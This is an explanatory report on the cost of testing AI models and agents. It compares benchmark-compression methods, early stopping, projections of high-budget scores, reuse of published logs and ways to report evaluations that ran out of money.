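At $3.76 per attempt, monthly releases make the average score slightly less precise. The reviewer makes a sixth as many attempts on each release, but the standard error rises only from 1.3 to 1.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Monthly releases weaken tests of reliability much more. The reviewer can no longer make the eight attempts per task needed for pass^8, and the lowest failure rate that a test with no failures can rule out is six times higher. At $26.54 per attempt, monthly releases leave too little money to try every task even once.

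Releases are already close to monthly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol in October and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic launched three versions of Claude Fable between June and November. A reviewer could spend the whole budget on two versions a year and skip the other ten, but most versions would then reach customers without an outside test. If the reviewer spread the money evenly across all twelve, the tests would detect a large change in average ability but could easily miss a new failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

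Running all 4,000 attempts on every monthly version would cost about $180,000 a year at $3.76 per attempt, or $1.27 million at $26.54. At the higher price, covering three developers with monthly releases would cost $3.8 million a year. Cottier estimated in 2025 that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year. On these figures, that estimate looks reasonable for a single benchmark of this size, but too low for a reviewer who needs several.

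## Which savings keep the result trustworthy?

Running a random fifth of a 500-task agent benchmark usually gives a score within a few points of the full result. Some methods can cut costs 100-fold or more on large sets of short questions, but none saves nearly that much on agent benchmarks. Several newer methods save money by predicting the results of tasks that haven't been run. These predictions are based on older models, so they are most likely to be wrong for a model with new abilities.

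Discounts are the safest saving because they lower the price of each token without changing the answers. At GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 prices, batching would take about $5,000 off the $10,100 evaluation of 100 questions. Batching is impractical for long agent runs because each turn would have to wait for the previous batch, but caching already makes those runs much cheaper.

### How 100 questions can replace 14,000

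Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, cut the multiple-choice test MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. Their method uses item response theory, which designers of exams such as the SAT use to estimate ability from a limited number of questions. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

```
p = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( α · θ − β ) ) )
```

Here θ is a short list of numbers for the model's abilities, α gives the weight of each ability on this question, and β is the question's difficulty. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted these values to published results from hundreds of models. A model tends to get the same result on questions with similar α and β, so an algorithm sorts the questions into 100 clusters and picks the question nearest the centre of each. A question that represents a cluster of 280 questions counts for 2% of the score.

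The 100 answers also give an estimate of θ, which the formula uses to predict the model's chance of answering each of the other 13,900 questions correctly. The final score blends this prediction with the weighted average of the 100 answers. It differed from the true score by about 2 points on average, and by more than 4 points for only one of 99 test models.

Most of this 140-fold saving is possible because MMLU is so large. For a model that gets 70% of the questions right, the score on 100 random questions would differ from the full score by about 3.7 points on average, and about 340 questions would reduce that error to 2 points. Random sampling would therefore cut the number of questions about 40-fold at the same accuracy, without data from other models. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that errors could grow if models' abilities rise quickly or if a new model fails easy questions while answering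 hard ones, and they recommend updating the selection of questions regularly.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, adjust the size of the test to the model's rank. Their algorithm, Flash-HELM, first tests a model on a sample of 20, then on 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set. If a model ranks 30th after the first stage and the ranking at that sample size is accurate to five places, its true rank is no better than 25th. It can't reach the top 20, so testing stops.

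Flash-HELM cut computation by up to 200-fold on seven models that Perlitz and colleagues had not used to design it. But a model that ranks near the top goes through every stage, so the algorithm saves least on the models that reviewers most want to test. They also found that dropping whole subjects from HELM made the rankings much less reliable than dropping questions within each subject. A reviewer who needs to shorten the test should therefore remove some questions from every subject.

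### Fewer tasks for agents

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to remove. TerminalBench has 89 tasks, and many other agent benchmarks have about 50. Even the compressed version of MMLU has more questions than TerminalBench has tasks.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail do little to distinguish between agents. Under item response theory, the information from a task is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is highest when p is 50%. The filter removed 44–70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, a 1.8- to 3.3-fold reduction (Hugging Face reports 2- to 3.5-fold). At median costs, it would save about $450 per agent across the six benchmarks with cost data.

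The shorter tests ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full ones. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. With random subsets of the same size, it fell as low as 0.54. Predictions of the actual scores were much worse, and Ndzomga recommends the filter only for rankings. The filter also requires full results from at least five to ten agents, and it failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were of medium difficulty.

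*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn et al., 2026) compares ways of choosing a subset of tasks to estimate a benchmark's full score. It uses published results from ten benchmarks rather than new agent runs. The table shows the median agent's error, in percentage points, on six of the benchmarks when the estimate uses a fifth of the tasks. USACO is a set of competitive programming problems.

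| Benchmark | Tasks run | Random | Middling difficulty | Category partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 of 500 | 3.3 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 122 of 607 | 3.0 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
| Online Mind2Web | 48 of 240 | 4.8 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| USACO | 62 of 307 | 4.2 | 12.3 | 13.8 |
| TerminalBench | 18 of 89 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 10 of 50 | 10.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

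Category partition groups tasks by features that are visible before any agent runs, such as the code repository, the length of the description and whether it contains an error message. It then takes one task from each group in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a score 0.8 points off the full benchmark's. The method had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on USACO its error was three times that of random sampling. A reviewer should try it on earlier agents' published results before relying on it.

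Random sampling has the advantage that its error is predictable. For n of a benchmark's N tasks and a success rate of p,

```
average miss ≈ 0.8 × √( p × (1 − p) / n × (1 − n / N) )
```

With 100 of 500 tasks and a success rate of 73%, this gives 3.2 points, close to the 3.3 that Asgari and colleagues measured. This figure covers only the error in estimating the score on all 500 tasks. A score from 100 tasks also predicts performance on new tasks less reliably than a score from all 500.

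Asgari and colleagues also selected the tasks that another model rated hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, agents failed 53% of these, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks. This selection helps a reviewer who wants many failures to study, but the score on these tasks was about 26 points below the score on the full benchmark.

Adaptive testing can do somewhat better than random sampling when plenty of past results exist. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026), a study done at Meta, examined 574 runs of a data-analysis agent. After each answer, an algorithm chose whichever of the 519 questions would most reduce uncertainty about the agent's abilities. With 200 questions, its estimate of the full score was off by 1.03 points on average. Random sampling was off by 1.79 points and would have needed about 330 questions to do as well.

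She and Lin still chose a fixed set of questions spread evenly across difficulty levels, because it was simpler to operate. They also tried reusing old results for questions the agent had consistently passed or failed. This was less accurate than random sampling with the same number of new answers, perhaps because a stored pass remains a pass even if an update has made the agent fail that question.

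### Stopping an attempt early

Agents often keep working after their result is clear. In one run from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026), the agent fixed a bug at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps mostly testing the fix. EarlyEval uses two small classifiers, one to predict success and one to predict failure, trained on other agents' attempts at the same benchmark. It runs both after every step, and when either one's confidence is high enough, it stops the run and uses that prediction as the result.

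On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of the runs early and predicted 95% of those results correctly. This saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens. The percentage is higher for input tokens because the last turns have the longest histories. Agents' scores shifted by 1.1 points on average, and by no more than about two points on two other benchmarks.

The classifiers learn to recognize hopeless runs from other agents' runs. If a new model can recover from mistakes that defeated those agents, EarlyEval could stop it too soon and record a failure. Shi and colleagues tested each agent with classifiers trained on all the others, which could include newer ones, so the test may understate this problem. A cautious reviewer could stop only the runs that seem to have succeeded and confirm each success with the benchmark's own grader. That would save less money, but it would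 not stop a run that could still recover.

### Projecting a high-budget score from cheap runs

In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) contrasts the budgets of typical safety evaluations, below $100, with the $10 million that a state could easily spend on inference. Brown proposes that safety evaluations project what a model could do with more computation. According to the abstract of a talk by Brown, developers should also update their preparedness frameworks, the rules they use to manage dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic high-compute use.

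The simplest projection assumes that every tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points, a pattern that METR notes in many published results:

```
score = a + b × log10( budget )
```

Suppose a model scores 30% with $1 per task, 40% with $10 and 50% with $100. Its score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending. The next table extends this trend to Brown's $10 million, assuming that the three measured scores come from separate runs and each has a standard error of 3 points.

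| Budget per task | Projected score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60% | 4.6 |
| $10,000 | 70% | 6.6 |
| $100,000 | 80% | 8.7 |
| $1 million | 90% | 10.7 |
| $10 million | 100% | 12.8 |

These errors cover only the noise in the three measurements. The projection could be off by much more if the real curve is not a straight line. For example, if the score levelled off at 55%, the projection for $10,000 would be 15 points too high. Brown's slides show a similar levelling off. Taking the majority vote of many answers raised the Minerva model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains ended before 100 answers.

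In AISI's software results, too, each tenfold increase in budget raised scores less at the upper end of the tested range. A line fitted to the lower budgets would therefore have overestimated the scores at the higher ones.

The opposite error, projecting too low a score, occurs when a task is solvable only above some token budget. AISI's 20-hour cybersecurity exercise needed at least 30 million tokens, so a reviewer who tested it at 1, 3 and 10 million would get three scores of zero and project zero at every budget. Partial credit can reveal progress before the first full success. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, score the exercise by how many of its 32 steps a model completes.

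AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget scores from cheaper runs, but it still lists whether this is possible as an open question. There seems to be no published test of such forecasts for agents. In the closest work, on rare harmful answers, Jones and colleagues extrapolated to more requests rather than larger budgets. Anyone with complete logs could run a better test at almost no cost, because a run capped at 10 million tokens also shows what the model had achieved by 1 million. They could fit the line to the first part of each run and compare its forecast with the rest.

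AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve keep getting harder as the budget rises. Once they stop, a reviewer could use that budget instead of a larger one. But finding that point requires testing beyond it at least once, and a small pilot can miss tasks that the model solves only with a larger budget. If 8% of tasks need the larger budget, as in AISI's cybersecurity suite, a pilot of ten random tasks has a 43% chance of including none of them. With 30 tasks, the chance is 8%.

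### Spending more only on selected tasks

A reviewer can run every task with a low cap first and raise the cap only where the result would affect a decision. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and an attempt ends as soon as a test confirms success. With a $5 cap, the model solves 60 tasks at an average of $2 each and spends $5 on each of the other 40, for a total of $320. Continuing all 40 to a $60 cap could add $2,200, bringing the total to $2,520. Starting with a $60 cap would cost the same, so running the test in stages saves money only if the reviewer leaves some unsolved tasks at the lower cap.

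The reviewer saves money by leaving some tasks unfinished. If the reviewer continues only ten, the maximum cost falls to $870. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack might continue the ten tasks that most resemble one. It is best to set the rule for choosing tasks before the first run, because otherwise the reviewer could keep paying for more runs until a preferred result appears. Flash-HELM applies the same principle to rankings, asking more questions only while a model could still reach a higher tier.

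The reviewer also has to continue each original attempt from the point where it stopped, which requires saving the history and the state of the machine. Starting the failed tasks again gives the model a second chance at them. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each task, rerunning only the failures raises its expected score to 84%, even with the same cap:

```
expected score = p + (1 − p) × p = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84
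```

Rerunning only the failures at a higher cap measures pass@2, so a reader might mistake the effect of a second attempt for the benefit of a larger budget. When the original attempts can't be continued, the reviewer can correct for this by also rerunning a random sample of the successes. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and 14 of the 40 failures succeed when rerun at the higher cap. The combined score is 74%. But if only 13 of 15 rerun successes pass again, about 52 of the original 60 would be expected to pass, and the estimate for one attempt at the higher cap is 66%. With only 15 reruns the estimate is rough, but successful attempts usually end early, so adding more takes little compute.

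### Using results that someone has already bought

Developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay to run the same model on the same benchmark. Hugging Face argues that they could avoid much of this cost by publishing their results in a common format. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides such a format, along with a public repository and software that converts logs from common testing tools.

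Each record in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) states who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, the generation settings and how they calculated the metrics. It can also include the output for each task, and this optional part matters most for saving money. With a log of every attempt and its token counts, rather than just a final score such as 62%, other people can recalculate the cost at new prices, draw the capability curve up to the original cap, or estimate pass^k if there were enough attempts.

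The research on cheaper testing relied on this kind of data. Ndzomga's study used published runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 attempts. Ndzomga says most benchmarks don't publish results for each task and agent. He recommends a single file with one row for each task-agent pair, giving the outcome, model, scaffold and date.

Reusing a log involves no statistical compromise, because it contains the same attempts the reviewer would otherwise have paid for. Hugging Face claims that even twofold reuse of expensive evaluations would save more money than all compression methods combined. That is hard to verify, and for agents, running a random fifth of the tasks already cuts the cost by more than half. Reuse has a clearer advantage on benchmarks where agents train models, since Hugging Face knows of no general way to compress those.

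Reusing logs also makes the reviewer depend on whoever ran the test. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a developer's log whether the developer discarded its worst runs. Rerunning a small random sample would give some protection against false results. Logs apply only to the exact version tested, so they quickly become less useful when a new version appears every month. Publishing the attempts can also put a benchmark's answers into the next model's training data, which is a reason to keep some tasks private.

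### Reporting a test that ran out of money

A reviewer who can't afford a complete test can still report clearly what the money bought. METR's survey of ways to measure agents generally avoids recommending one over another, because they answer different questions. These are four of them:

| Measure | Question it answers | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a stated cap | What can the model do with this budget? | Scores still rise beyond the cap |
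| Capability curve | How much does a larger budget help? | Budgets larger than any tested |
| Cost of reaching a fixed score | How much does this level of ability cost? | The model never reaches the score |
| Expenditure horizon | Up to what budget does the agent match people? | The agent wins at every budget |

A capped score provides a lower bound, and the reviewer can often give an upper bound too. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, gives a wrong final answer on 10 and runs out of budget on 30. With one answer per task, the score under a larger cap could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. A reviewer who reports only 60% is counting all 30 unfinished tasks as failures.

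METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon for problems where progress is a matter of degree, such as making a program faster:

```
expenditure horizon = largest budget x at which
                      agent's score with x ≥ human's score with x
```

METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Answers from two frequent contributors implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then ran agents that started from a record of about 86 seconds, spending more than $10,000, and estimated horizons of $0 to $3,000.

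The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster. People could achieve that for around $2,500, so an agent that never gets past 1% has a horizon of at most that amount. If the human cost is instead $5,000 per 1%, the limit doubles. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain but expects comparisons between agents to be more reliable than the dollar figures.

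This measure can also limit the cost of testing, since the reviewer doesn't have to find a plateau. If an agent has improved the result by only 1% after $5,000, and people would have reached 2% for the same money, it is reasonable to stop, although a later breakthrough could put the agent ahead again. The budget has to cover the agents' experiments on rented chips as well as tokens, since those experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most of METR's runs. The reviewer also has to test the final program again, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate its performance. When METR did this, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared.

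The Decoder notes that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the dollar figures are weak evidence about the models on sale in late 2026. If an agent outperforms people at every budget, its expenditure horizon has no finite value. In that case, METR's survey suggests choosing a fixed score and dividing what people would spend to reach it by what the agent spends.
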